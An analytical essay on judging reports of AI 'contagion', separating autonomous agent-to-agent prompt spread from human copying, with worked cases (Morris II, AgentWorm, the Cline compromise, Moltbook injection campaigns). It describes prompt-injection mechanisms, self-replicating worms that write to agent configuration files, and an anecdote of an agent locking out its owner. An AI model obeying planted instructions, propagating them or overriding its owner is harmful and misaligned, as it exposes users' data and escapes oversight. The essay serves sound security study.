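# Telling autonomous propagation from human-mediated copying in reports of AI contagion

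## What is said to spread, and the ways it can travel

Large language models are programs that continue a text piece by piece. Chatbots run on them, and so do agents, which are language models inside software that lets them read, write and act through tools over many steps, for instance by fetching web pages, sending email or posting on a forum. Since 2025, several reports have claimed that certain prompts, and certain characters that models adopt, spread by themselves from one such system to another. The reports borrow terms such as "infection", "parasite" and "worm" from epidemiology and computer security, and with them the assumption that the prompt or character spreads without human help. That may be true in some cases, but in others a person copied it or nothing spread at all.

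### How text gets from one model into another

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message, any web page an agent has just fetched and the output of its tools as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), called the context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database, where a programmer can mark a customer's input as data so that the engine never runs it as a command. A language model has no such built-in marking and only predicts the next token. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI scoring assistant to approve it, and the assistant may do so. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers make it harder by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions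 and by labelling outside text as data, but David C doubts that anything will rule it out.

A claim of contagion depends on the difference between exposure, when a model reads a text, and uptake, when the model then behaves as the text directs. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) separated the two in an experiment with two open-weight models. They gave each model 2,000 hostile instructions embedded in material such as support tickets. The Qwen model followed 800 of them and the Gemma model followed 569. Because they had replaced some failed attacks with stronger ones, these counts are a poor guide to how often models follow such instructions in ordinary use. They did not count a model as following an instruction if it only quoted, described, translated or refused it. By the same rule, fifty accounts that quote a strange sentence to warn other people about it would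 count as fifty exposures and no uptake.

A model's own remarks do not settle the matter either. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where a smaller model had encountered a planted instruction. In 47% of those turns, the model named the risk but still took an action that did nothing to guard against it.

Uptake turns into spread once the model can write where another model will read, for example through a forum account, an email account or a folder it shares with other agents. A carrier is an agent, conversation or account in which the text is active, and a hop is one passage of the text from a carrier to a new one.

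Memory can keep an agent carrying a piece of text from one session to the next. According to OpenClaw's documentation, agents in this open-source framework write notes to plain text files, and the software loads some of those files into the context when a later session starts. A sentence saved in one of the loaded files returns without any new exposure from outside. The current version excludes material from untrusted sources from the background process that promotes notes into long-term memory. This restriction applies only to promotion, so the daily notes from today and yesterday still load when a user starts a new session.

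### An instruction and a character

The reports conflate two different things. One is the self-replicating prompt, which is text that leads a model reading it to put the same text, or a working variant, where another model will read it. Researchers have built these in the laboratory. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) mentions two: Morris II, which travels by email, and Prompt Infection, which passes between agents inside a single system. Because the instruction to copy is part of the text, an investigator can look for the same string, or a recognisable variant, in what an agent read and in what it later wrote.

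The other is a persona, a recognisable character that a model keeps up across one or more conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters in the first phase of training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a passage in the right voice is enough to bring out a character that the receiving model could already play, so the character itself doesn't have to move from one machine to another. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* estimated that about a paragraph would be enough.

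Lopez's (2025) essay described the Spiral personas, the best-known family of such characters. They are mystical figures that users meet in conversation and then share. In these communities, a "seed" is a prompt meant to call up such a persona, and a "spore" is a file meant to restore a particular one.

Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the pattern of text replicates itself and the persona is a symptom. A persona can be sincerely friendly while the text behind it spreads aggressively, and a persona that announces a plan to spread may not spread at all, so neither its tone nor its stated plans are evidence about hops. A persona also has no fixed wording, so a claim that one has spread usually rests on resemblance, which is weaker evidence than a matching string.

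### One sentence in fifty accounts

Suppose a researcher searches a forum used by AI agents and finds this (invented) sentence under posts from fifty accounts: "We forget every night, so leave a light on for the next one."

The sentence may have passed from agent to agent. In that case, one agent ended a post with the sentence and asked readers to save and repeat it. A second agent read the post, wrote the sentence into its memory file and ended its own next post with it, and a third picked it up from the second. No owner typed the sentence or told an agent to use it. Spread is autonomous propagation when no person chooses to pass the text on at any step.

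People may instead have spread the sentence because they liked it. One owner posted it on Reddit, and forty-nine others pasted it into their own agents' instructions. All fifty agents now publish it, and the forum looks the same as it would if they had picked it up from one another. This is human-mediated copying, in which a person copies, posts or pastes the text, or orders an agent to pass it on. It can happen without any agents. For example, one user who commented under *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had used a short string of symbols to call up the same persona in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi.

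Independent re-emergence means that the same content appears in many places without passing between them, because the models, instructions or users are alike. For example, fifty owners might ask the same model for a closing line about its lack of memory and all get the same one. There is some evidence that different models are alike enough for this to happen. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to a range of models and found strikingly similar answers across them, some with long verbatim stretches in common. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the test to other languages and added a comparison with human answers. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, answers from different models averaged 0.750 and answers from different people averaged 0.657.

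*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this proves. The 2025 paper treated a similarity score above 0.8 as convergence, but in the 2026 paper's test, between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even though they expressed really different ideas. The 2026 paper argues that much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same question, and leaves open whether the hivemind is real. This dispute matters less when judging a report of contagion, because a shared model and a shared prompt can both produce similarity without contact, and agents on one forum may well have the same model and much the same instructions. A stronger caution is that similarity scores measure meaning, so they can miss the difference between a shared theme and a long, odd sentence repeated word for word in fifty places, which needs more explaining.

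AI agents can produce the same themes without passing them to one another. Moltbook, a forum for OpenClaw agents that opened in January 2026, soon filled with posts about machine consciousness. The programmer Simon Willison told the *New York Times*, in a passage he reprinted on his blog, that the bots were playing out science fiction of the kind in their training data. Lopez could not say how far the Spiral personas share an ideology and how far they just converge on the same motifs.

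Training also makes the category less clear. Douglas treats text that people post and a later model learns from as a separate route, and Lopez says this is the explicit purpose of many of the personas' manifestos. A sentence learned this way could appear in fifty conversations without passing from one to another, although it did travel into the training data months earlier.

The last possibility is fabrication, in which one person registers fifty accounts and runs a script that posts the sentence under all fifty names within a minute. People are behind the posts in human-mediated copying too, but there fifty people each decide to repeat the sentence, while a fabricator only fakes the spread. This takes little effort. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found that a person could get past Moltbook's check on who was posting, by hand or with a model's help, and then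 post by script through agent accounts. It also identified two spam campaigns on the site, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

### Mixed chains

A single episode can combine several of these. Douglas compares the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then convert their neighbours. The fifty accounts could have a similar history, in which the sentence emerged twice by chance and agents and owners then spread it to the other accounts.

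In the most common mixed case, messages pass alternately through models and people. Lopez describes long exchanges on Reddit between two personas, each on its own user's account. One model writes a message, its user posts it, the other user pastes it into another model, and the reply comes back the same way. She suspects that the elaborate openings and sign-offs in these exchanges exist partly to show the user which part to copy. Someone who saw only the thread might well think the two models were in direct contact.

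On Moltbook, human involvement comes early. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined. Its owner sent it a link to a file with instructions to add a task to its heartbeat, the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent at set intervals without a person prompting it. The task was to fetch a page from Moltbook's site every four hours or more and follow the instructions on it. A person therefore started the process, but the timer kept it running, and whoever controlled the site could rewrite the instructions. The owner also continues to influence the agent. 10a Labs points out that people write the configuration files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, and that these instructions can then spread among agents, with results that no single person controls. An owner ordered the copying if they wrote "end every post with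 the line about the light", but not if they wrote "be sociable" and the agent then picked up the line from another agent.

The email worm is harder to classify. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes Morris II as a prompt that each assistant forwards to the next, and defines a worm as something that replicates without human help. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe the same line of research but include a human user. The planted prompt sits in the user's mailbox, the assistant works it into a draft when she asks for help with a new email, and she sends the email without knowing the prompt is there. The definitions above don't clearly settle whether she passed the text on, and forcing an answer would lose information. It is better to record that the hop needed a person's action and that she didn't know she was spreading the prompt, because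 both facts affect how fast such a prompt can travel and what would stop it.

For these reasons, the question "autonomous or human?" should be asked about each hop, since it usually has no true answer for a whole episode. Suppose one owner wrote the sentence about the light into an agent's instructions, twelve other agents picked it up from that agent's posts, and a screenshot then led thirty-seven more owners to paste it into their agents' instructions. The headline "A phrase spread to fifty AI agents" would be correct, but only twelve of the forty-nine hops ran from agent to agent. All twelve started from the first agent's account, so none of the agents that picked up the sentence there passed it on to another agent.

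### What depends on the answer

Spread sustains itself only while each carrier produces, on average, more than one new carrier; epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. For a text that people pass around, the number may stay above 1 for a while, then drop below it when they get bored or lose access to the model they used. Something like this may have happened to the Spiral personas. In the comments under *Persona Parasitology*, a writer who had tracked individual cases rechecked them and reported that only about half were still active in December. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk, who had analysed no data, had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a half and a third of their earlier level. Other commenters connect the decline with the retirement of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind most of the cases. That would fit re-emergence better than fading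 human interest, since a persona that one model produced unprompted would disappear when that model was retired.

If hops between agents keep a text's reproduction number above 1, it can keep spreading for as long as the agents run and can reach one another. Agents on a timer don't lose interest, so this can continue whether or not anyone is still watching. Douglas also argues that a text that depends on its user to pass it on spreads less well if the user breaks down, which puts some limit on how destructive it can be. That limit disappears if transmission no longer depends on people, though he thinks it is unclear whether harm to people would increase.

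The remedies also depend on the route. For passage between agents, the obvious measures restrict what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text. David C favours a rule under which a model that processes somebody's text drops to that person's privileges, and he warns against filters for known phrases because an attacker can always reword them. *AgentWorm* (2026) found that OpenClaw's built-in isolation stopped a laboratory worm completely, but that operators rarely switched it on. None of these measures stops people from copying and pasting the text themselves. For that route, the places to intervene are the forums where people post and, as Douglas suggests, the memory features and the readiness to adopt a user's persona that keep such characters going. Re-emergence calls for changes to training or shared instructions, and searching for a first carrier would be wasted effort. Forums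 can counter fabrication with better checks on accounts and limits on how fast they can post.

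## What has to be shown before spread counts as autonomous

A claim that a prompt spread from agent to agent covers several events, and an investigator can check each one separately. *AgentWorm* includes a timestamped record of one laboratory run. The researchers had used a script to infect an agent called Alice. At 14:32:50 Alice messaged a newcomer, Bob, asking it to add some steps to its configuration file, and Bob edited the file 25 seconds later. At 14:34:10 another agent, Carol, joined the channel and said hello. Bob sent Carol the same steps 35 seconds later.

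The run contains an exposure (Bob read the message), an uptake (Bob changed its file as the message asked) and a re-emission (Bob wrote the text out where another agent would read it). This counts as autonomous propagation only if Carol also acted on the text and no person chose to pass it on at either step. The printed run covers Carol's response only in a summary line, which is not enough on its own to show whether Carol acted on the text.

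### How each link can be missing

A post can sit on a forum for weeks without any agent fetching it, so its presence there doesn't show that any agent read it. Even when an agent is known to have read the post, its behaviour may have changed for another reason, such as its owner giving it the same instruction that morning. Timing alone can't exclude this. The case is stronger if similar agents that never read the post don't behave the same way. Such controls are easy to arrange in the laboratory. *AgentWorm*, for example, reset the whole environment before every trial so that nothing left over from an earlier trial could explain the result.

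An agent can re-emit a prompt without taking it up. For example, it may quote the prompt in a warning, which may still infect the next reader. Uptake is harder to notice when an agent spreads the text without behaving strangely. *AgentWorm* tested an OpenClaw setting that restricts shell commands. With the setting on, the share of trials in which the worm's harmful commands ran fell from 71% to zero. But the text still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials (79% before) and was re-emitted in 70% (76% before). An investigator who looks only for strange behavior would miss these agents, which the paper calls asymptomatic carriers.

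The hardest thing to establish is that no person chose to spread the text, partly because a person can be involved in a hop without choosing it. *AgentWorm* tested whether an infected agent would pass the text on by sending it an ordinary, harmless prompt and checking whether the reply contained the text. The prompt gave the agent a reason to write but contained no request for the text. To rule out such a request, an investigator needs the agent's standing instructions and its user's prompts as well as the message itself. Outsiders rarely have those instructions and prompts, because the agents' owners and the companies that run the services hold them.

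### Why two hops in a row are the minimum

Suppose an owner tells an agent to post a persuasive line, and a second agent reads it and adopts it. No person chose that second step, but the first agent posted the line because its owner told it to, and the second has so far changed only its own behaviour. This shows that the line can influence a reader. Showing that it can also turn a reader into a source requires the second agent, which got the line from an agent and not from a person, to pass it to a third that also adopts it.

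A report still has to show a second hop, however many first hops it documents. In the invented forum case, all twelve hops between agents started from one account, so it was a broadcast, and closing that account would have ended it. Closing the first account in a chain would not stop the later carriers.

Showing propagation takes at least two hops, and two are still weak evidence. The second hop might be a fluke, and a text that survives two rounds of copying may not survive the fifth, so longer chains are needed to rule out both problems.

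### The Cline package

The compromise of Cline in February 2026 is a good test because people described it as a near-worm at the time and the numbers were large. Cline is a coding assistant, and developers install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February someone published an unauthorised version with an added script that installed OpenClaw. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, reports that the exposure lasted about eight hours and that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release.

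Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) soon presented this as a count of machines in its headline, although its text refers to downloads. A download count isn't a count of developers' machines, because automated build systems also download packages and one computer can download the same package several times.

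An AI agent was involved at the beginning. Cline had set up Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could file, and had given it permission to run shell commands. Rizwan explains how instructions hidden in a report's title could have made the agent run an attacker's code and, after some further steps, exposed the credentials for publishing the package. Cline removed the agent within half an hour of a researcher publishing the flaw on 9 February, but deleted the wrong npm credential. Eight days later, a third party used the one that still worked. So there may have been one exposure and one uptake, both at Cline. After that, a person published a package, and npm delivered it to anyone who requested it.

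The machines that received OpenClaw fail the test at the first link. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the script neither installed nor started the gateway, OpenClaw's background service. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, assumed that OpenClaw was still running on many of the machines, which is hard to reconcile with Plate's finding unless the owners started it themselves. Lemmer-Webber also noted that OpenClaw seemed to have arrived without instructions, so even a running agent may have had none to read. None of these accounts reports any spread from these machines to others.

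The size of the incident can also be explained without contagion. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline for the thirty days up to the attack, or about 4,650 every eight hours on average. The incident's four thousand downloads are roughly what such a popular package gets in that time anyway.

Lemmer-Webber called the Cline incident a first hint of an agent worm but said it wasn't one yet, and predicted in the same post that a real one would use a developer's credentials to plant itself in other projects. If an agent from the incident had compromised another project this way, that would have been a first hop, and a further project compromised from there would have been a second.

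### What a complete record looks like

Laboratory studies come closest to a complete record because the researchers control every agent and can keep every message. Two of these studies measured each link.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested the email worm Morris II on an email assistant they built themselves. They used real mail from the public archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and gave each of 20 randomly chosen employees a database of 100 messages, half sent and half received. When the assistant drafts an email, it searches the employee's database for similar messages and adds them to the model's context. A planted email has no effect until a search retrieves it, so the researchers could measure exposure by how often that happened. With the search set to return 70% of the database, a planted email was retrieved 77.1% of the time when it opened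 with a paragraph about Enron and 19.5% of the time when it opened with general greetings.

Cohen and colleagues then ran the whole sequence. With 20 emails in the context, the search found the planted email and the model copied its text into the draft, along with private information from other messages, about one time in five. The rate was similar for replies and for drafts the assistant expanded, but lower for emails written from a subject line alone. They conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. At that rate, a carrier would have to write more than five emails to people whose assistants weren't yet infected to produce more than one new carrier on average.

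In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues followed the text over 20 hops by putting the 20 employees in 50 different random orders and feeding each assistant's output to the next as an incoming email. The assistants still copied the text and carried out its data theft in more than 90% of runs up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the figure had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. It also varied by model, staying at around 100% throughout for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling to 64% by the last hop for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

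The test assumed that two steps in that chain, search and sending, would succeed. Cohen and colleagues placed the planted email in the context at every hop, so the 20-hop figures leave out the chance that the search would have missed it. The test also had no users, and a program forwarded each draft. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that some of the workflows need a person to send it. Cohen and colleagues accept that a person reading the draft could see at least the stolen information. The test is good evidence that a text can survive 20 rounds of copying by a model, but it didn't measure whether a person would have sent the draft at each hop.

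The same study automated the search for re-emitted text with a detector that looks for long overlaps between the emails a model has just read and what it then writes. On the test data, it caught every planted prompt and falsely flagged about one in 66 ordinary drafts. Cohen and colleagues hadn't tested it against an attacker who rewords the text to avoid detection.

*AgentWorm* is closer to a real deployment because it ran unmodified OpenClaw. (*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which describes a cross-framework worm, cites it under its first title, ClawWorm.) The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models and scored persistence, execution and propagation separately. For persistence, they looked for the worm's text in the agent's configuration file. For execution, they restarted the agent and checked the disk for evidence that the worm's command had run. For propagation, they used the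 harmless prompt described above. A trial counted as a success only if it passed all three checks, and 63% did.

| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Separate scores show where a chain breaks. The text often got into Kimi's configuration, but Kimi then refused to run the command, which a single success rate would have hidden. To test persistence further, the researchers restarted the agent five times in 90 more trials, and the text was still in the file every time.

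"Propagation" in this table means only that the agent sent the text out again. The researchers separately tested whether another agent then took it up, using 90 chains that they cut off at five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when each agent recommended an infected add-on package to the next and 4.1 when it shared a web link. The average was 3.0 when each agent had to write the instructions out itself, because the wording weakened with each retelling, from an order to a suggestion. Packages and web pages avoid this problem because every agent gets the same file, but they depend on that file staying online.

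Both studies show that autonomous spread is feasible, but not that an outbreak has occurred. *AgentWorm* expects slower spread and lower success per hop outside the laboratory, where channels are busy, owners change settings and people may notice an odd request. Matsuoka says Morris II establishes feasibility but not an uncontrolled worm on public email systems. The same goes for worms that break into machines, such as the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which ran only inside a contained virtual network.

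### Autonomous hops in a spread that people sustain

A log with two successive hops proves that a text propagated autonomously at least once. Whether it would keep spreading depends on the reproduction number, which can be misleading when it combines copying by people with copying by agents.

Suppose that, on average, each agent carrying a prompt directly produces 0.2 new carriers. It also recruits 0.9 people who like what they read, and each recruit sets up 1.1 agents whose instructions include the prompt.

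| | New agents | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Each carrying agent produces | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Each recruited person produces | 1.1 | 0 |

Epidemiologists treat such a table as a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the numbers multiply at each step once the mix of agents and people has settled. Here the eigenvalues solve λ² − 0.2λ − 0.99 = 0, so they are 1.1 and −0.9, and the dominant one is 1.1. Adding up each row is a simpler way to get the same answer. An agent adds 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 to the next step and a person also adds 1.1, so the total grows by 10% each time. For example, 100 agents lead to 20 agents and 90 people, and those 110 lead to 103 agents and 18 people, or 121 in all.

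Without the people, each carrier leads to an average of only 0.2 others, so every introduction soon dies out. One introduced agent leads to 0.2 others, those lead to 0.04, and the series adds up to an average of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 carriers, including the first.

An investigator studying the growing population would still find many autonomous hops. Once the mix has settled, 0.2 of every 1.1 new agents, or about 18%, receive the prompt directly from another agent. For every 1,000 agents that people set up, about 200 would receive the prompt directly from one of them, and another 40 would receive it from those 200. That makes about 40 chains of two successive hops, each of which would pass the test above. The investigator could correctly report that agents were passing the prompt to one another and that the number of carriers was growing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent-to-agent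 transmission explained the growth.

Matsuoka works through a similar case with two classes of carrier. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, but each feeds the other, so the combined figure is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting what they can store lowers it to 0.381. So an investigator who looks at each route alone and finds none strong enough hasn't shown that a prompt will die out.

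*AgentWorm* projects a reproduction number of 4.2 for its worm by multiplying the 84% success rate on the most compliant model by an assumed five contacts per round. With a single contact, the same calculation gives 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. Measuring the number in the field would mean counting how many new carriers each known carrier produced, including those that produced none, and recording whether a person set up each new one. An estimate based only on the chains that somebody noticed would be too high.

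### A rule for "in the wild"

Antivirus researchers had to distinguish computer viruses in circulation from those that existed only in collections. From the 1990s many relied on the WildList, which was compiled from virus specialists' reports. The WildList's *PC Viruses in the Wild* (February 1995) required each entry to rest on incidents in which the specialist had received a sample and positively identified it. Rumours and unverified reports didn't count, and the list dropped any virus that had gone unreported for more than a year. It also warned readers not to take an entry as a sign that a virus was common.

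Most of this would carry over to prompts, but "sample" would need a new definition. A virus is a program, so another specialist can run it on a similar computer and watch it copy itself. What a prompt does depends on the model, its version, the operator's instructions, the agent's memory and the tools it can use, so a sample would have to include all of these. The person receiving it would have to run it repeatedly, alongside a harmless text of similar length, to compare how often the model passes each one on. Nobody can repeat the test once the developer withdraws the model, which can happen quite soon, so a year may be too long to keep an unconfirmed entry.

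Identification is also harder. Cohen and colleagues counted only identical strings as copies, and they note that this undercounts because a reworded version can have the same effect. A list would need an agreed test for variants, probably that the new version makes a model do the same thing and that its wording can be traced to the old one. Reports should also come from separate incidents, so screenshots of one thread sent in by three people would count as one incident.

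For claims of autonomy, the most important difference between a prompt and a computer virus is that a found copy of a prompt is weaker evidence that it spread by itself. Once a specialist has shown that a virus copies itself, a sample on a stranger's computer is fairly good evidence that it did so there. A prompt can replicate in a test and still have reached every known account because people pasted it. An entry for a prompt would therefore need both a working sample and a log from at least one incident showing that it spread without a person choosing to pass it on. Without the log, the entry should record only that the text is in circulation.

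### A scale of evidence

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each link separately, and warns that a path remains hypothetical until someone observes the whole of it, even if every link has worked in some laboratory. The scale below applies the same principle to reports from outside the laboratory. Each case gets the highest grade supported entirely by evidence from one incident.

1. A screenshot, or an agent's own statement that it has caught or spread something. This shows at most that somebody or something produced the text.
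2. The same unusual wording in several public places, with dates. The text is in circulation, and human copying, a common source and fabrication are all still possible.
3. A preserved sample from the incident that other people have run on the same model and set-up, and that the model repeats and acts on. The text could spread by itself.
4. One logged hop, with the text in an agent's context, a change in what the agent does, and no instruction from a person that accounts for it. One agent has influenced another.
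5. Two or more successive logged hops, in which an agent that caught the text from another agent passed it to a further one that took it up, again without a person choosing to pass it on. This is autonomous propagation.
6. Logs of many chains, including those that died out, that separate the carriers people set up from the carriers other agents produced. If each carrier still produces more than one new carrier after the investigator leaves out everything that went through people, the spread sustains itself without them.

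## Which records exist, who holds them, and what is missing

Documenting two successive hops usually takes records from several parties. Suppose an agent called Ada posts the sentence about the light on Moltbook. Another agent, Ben, reads the post, saves the sentence and posts it again, and a third, Cleo, picks it up from Ben. The companies behind the three models, the company behind Moltbook and the agents' three owners each hold part of the evidence, while everyone else sees only the posts.

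| Holder | Records | What they could prove | How long they last | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Everything the agent sent to the model and everything the model returned, including tool calls | Exposure, uptake, and whether a person's prompt asked for it | As long as the provider's policy and the customer's contract allow | The provider; outsiders by invitation or legal order |
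| Platform operator | Keys, network addresses, the time of each request | Delivery of a text to an account, re-emission, one operator behind several accounts | As long as the operator chooses | The operator; outsiders by invitation or legal order |
| Agent owner | Configuration, memory files, chat history, local logs | Lasting uptake, and whether the owner's instructions account for it | Until the owner or the agent changes or deletes them | The owner, and anyone the owner shows them to |
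| The public | Posts, archives, screenshots | Re-emission, and the order in which posts appeared | Until someone deletes them; archives keep what they copied | Anyone |

### What each holder could prove

An agent's whole context passes through its model provider. Ben's provider could therefore find Ada's sentence in a page Ben had fetched, followed by Ben's request to save it, with no message from Ben's owner in between. Few other records could document a hop as well. Edwards (2026) notes in *The rise of Moltbook* that OpenClaw runs on owners' devices, but most owners connected it to Claude or GPT, whose makers can see the instructions and tool calls.

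If Ben runs on Claude and Cleo on GPT, two competing companies each hold half of the records of the chain. If an owner runs a model on their own hardware, no provider has a record. In February 2026, Edwards thought hobbyists might be able to run a capable agent this way within a year or two. *When Agents Talk* found posts offering agents free use of a model through an unknown server. If an agent accepted, whoever ran that server would have the fullest record of what the agent read and did.

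A platform's request log could show that Ben's key was used to fetch a page containing Ada's post at 14:00 and to post the same sentence at 14:01. It couldn't show that Ben's model had read the post, because the software might have passed the model only part of the page. It also couldn't show who was using the key. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) points out that a person with a key could post as an agent. Network addresses help detect fabrication, since fifty accounts that post from one home address probably have one operator. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so it presumably holds whatever logs survive.

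The owner's configuration and memory files can help show whether a person told the agent to do it, which the platform's log does not establish. Copies of Ben's files from before and after the hop would show that the sentence was added between them. A single copy shows only that the sentence is there now, and either Ben or his owner could have written it.

Without such files, a story about an agent can be impossible to check. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* repeated a claim that an agent told to "save the environment" had spammed other agents and locked its owner out of all accounts until somebody unplugged it. A reader asked in the comments whether there was convincing evidence or it might be a prank. The owner's local logs and the account providers' records of password changes could have shown whether it happened, but the newsletter cited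 neither.

The public record is by far the easiest to obtain. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million Moltbook posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. A collection like this, of any size, shows what agents wrote but not what they read, except where a reply or quotation reveals it.

Public records also disappear. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* described a manifesto calling for a purge of humanity and said the agent behind it already seemed to be gone from the site. Michael Riegler, who helped build an archive of Moltbook within four days of its launch, said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that following such a platform's development requires data from the very beginning. Screenshots are even less reliable. Li cites an analysis that found that several of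 the most viral ones came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never been on the platform.

### Counting malicious texts as infections

The most common error in reports of contagion is to count malicious texts and present the total as the number of infected agents. People most often do this with a figure from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam of Simula, a research laboratory in Oslo. They found 506 posts, 2.6% of their sample, with embedded instructions meant to manipulate any agent that read them.

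The sample consisted of 19,802 posts by 8,827 agents, plus 2,812 comments, all from 28 to 31 January 2026. Moltbook reported 44,091 posts and 232,813 comments at the time, so Riegler and Gautam had about 45% of the posts but only about 1% of the comments. Their report describes the sentiment analysis in detail but defines prompt injection only in general terms. It gives no rule for deciding which posts counted as prompt injection, so readers can't tell how many of the 506 it counted might be harmless.

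The main example is an account called thehackerman, which posted 60 times, almost always with the same text. A hidden passage asked AI agents to upvote the post and follow another account, Hackerclaw, but didn't ask them to repeat anything. An agent that obeyed would have changed a vote count or a follower list without passing the instructions on to other agents, so the payload would have had a reproduction number of zero even if every reader had obeyed.

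Agents that obeyed the post would also have left traces at Moltbook. Its operator could have checked whether accounts that had just fetched the post were unusually likely to follow Hackerclaw next. Riegler and Gautam worked from the public posts and had no record of which accounts had fetched which posts. Simula's abstract nevertheless calls the manipulation techniques "both effective and scalable". The count of attempts may support "scalable", but it doesn't show that the techniques were effective.

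Moltbook claimed about 1.5 million agents, but fewer than 1% appeared in Riegler and Gautam's sample. They also speculate that the rest could be a dormant botnet that an injection would activate. Li notes that a simple loop could create accounts without limit, so many of them may instead have been empty registrations.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes a cascade in which one injection spreads through the whole ecosystem, then cites the 506 attacks as early evidence that the risk isn't hypothetical. The attacks are evidence of attempted manipulation, but not of a cascade.

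The percentage of posts that carry a payload is a poor measure of infection, which also depends on how many posts agents read and how often they act on the payloads. In a hypothetical forum where 2.6% of posts carry a payload, an agent that reads *n* random posts and acts on a fraction *u* of the payloads it reads has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.026*u*)ⁿ of acting on at least one.

| Posts each agent reads | Share of payloads it acts on | Agents that act on at least one |
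|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 |
| 100 | none | 0 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 100 | 1 in 5 | about 4,060 |
| 500 | 1 in 5 | about 9,260 |

All five rows describe a forum where 2.6% of posts carry payloads. Real agents don't read posts at random. A ranking system can show one payload to thousands of agents and bury a hundred others, so payloads may make up a much larger or smaller share of what agents read than of what is posted.

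Researchers can sometimes measure uptake using only their own logs. Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, put links to its own website in Moltbook posts and recorded which agents followed them. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents*, more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited within a week. These visits show agents changing their behaviour in response to a text, which a count of posts can't show. However, visiting a link is a small request, and doing so doesn't make the visiting agent spread the text. The Decoder also reports that narrative posts worked where crude injections failed. If that holds generally, the payloads that are easiest to find and count may be the ones agents are least likely to obey.

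The published figures are hard to compare, even as counts of attempts. *When Agents Talk* put 1.48% of posts in a category that covers injections but also scams and malware. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published analysis, put injection attempts alone at 10.07%. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reported shares of attacks rather than posts, with prompt injection at 3.7% and social engineering at 31.9%. The figures cover different dates and use different definitions, so a rise from one to another is not evidence that anything spread.

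### Two campaigns from two accounts

*When Agents Talk* has a larger sample and a clearer method than the Simula report. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February, and used a language model to sort them into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. The paper's main result is that 18.28% of posts were harmful, but most of these were classed as manipulative. That category includes flattery and appeals to fear, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. A security specialist reviewed the 3,378 posts that the model marked as malicious.

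The two spam campaigns in the sample came to 7,179 posts, all from Hackerclaw and thehackerman on 31 January. One repeated a slogan about AI agents uniting. It began with a single post at 04:24, apparently a test, followed by 199 posts in one minute at 15:49 and 4,999 in one minute at 16:06. The other was 1,884 posts that opened with a friendly greeting and contained a hidden block of fake commands to upvote and follow, made to look like a system instruction.

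10a Labs infers from these patterns that one operator probably controlled both accounts. This is reasonable, because an agent that writes a fresh post each time its heartbeat wakes it doesn't produce 83 identical posts a second, so a script almost certainly did. But an agent with command-line access can also write and run a script, and who started this one can't be determined from the posts alone. Riegler said more firmly that thehackerman and another abusive account "were instructed to have this behaviour", but he cited no record of an instruction. Such a record might be in Moltbook's request logs or the operator's command history.

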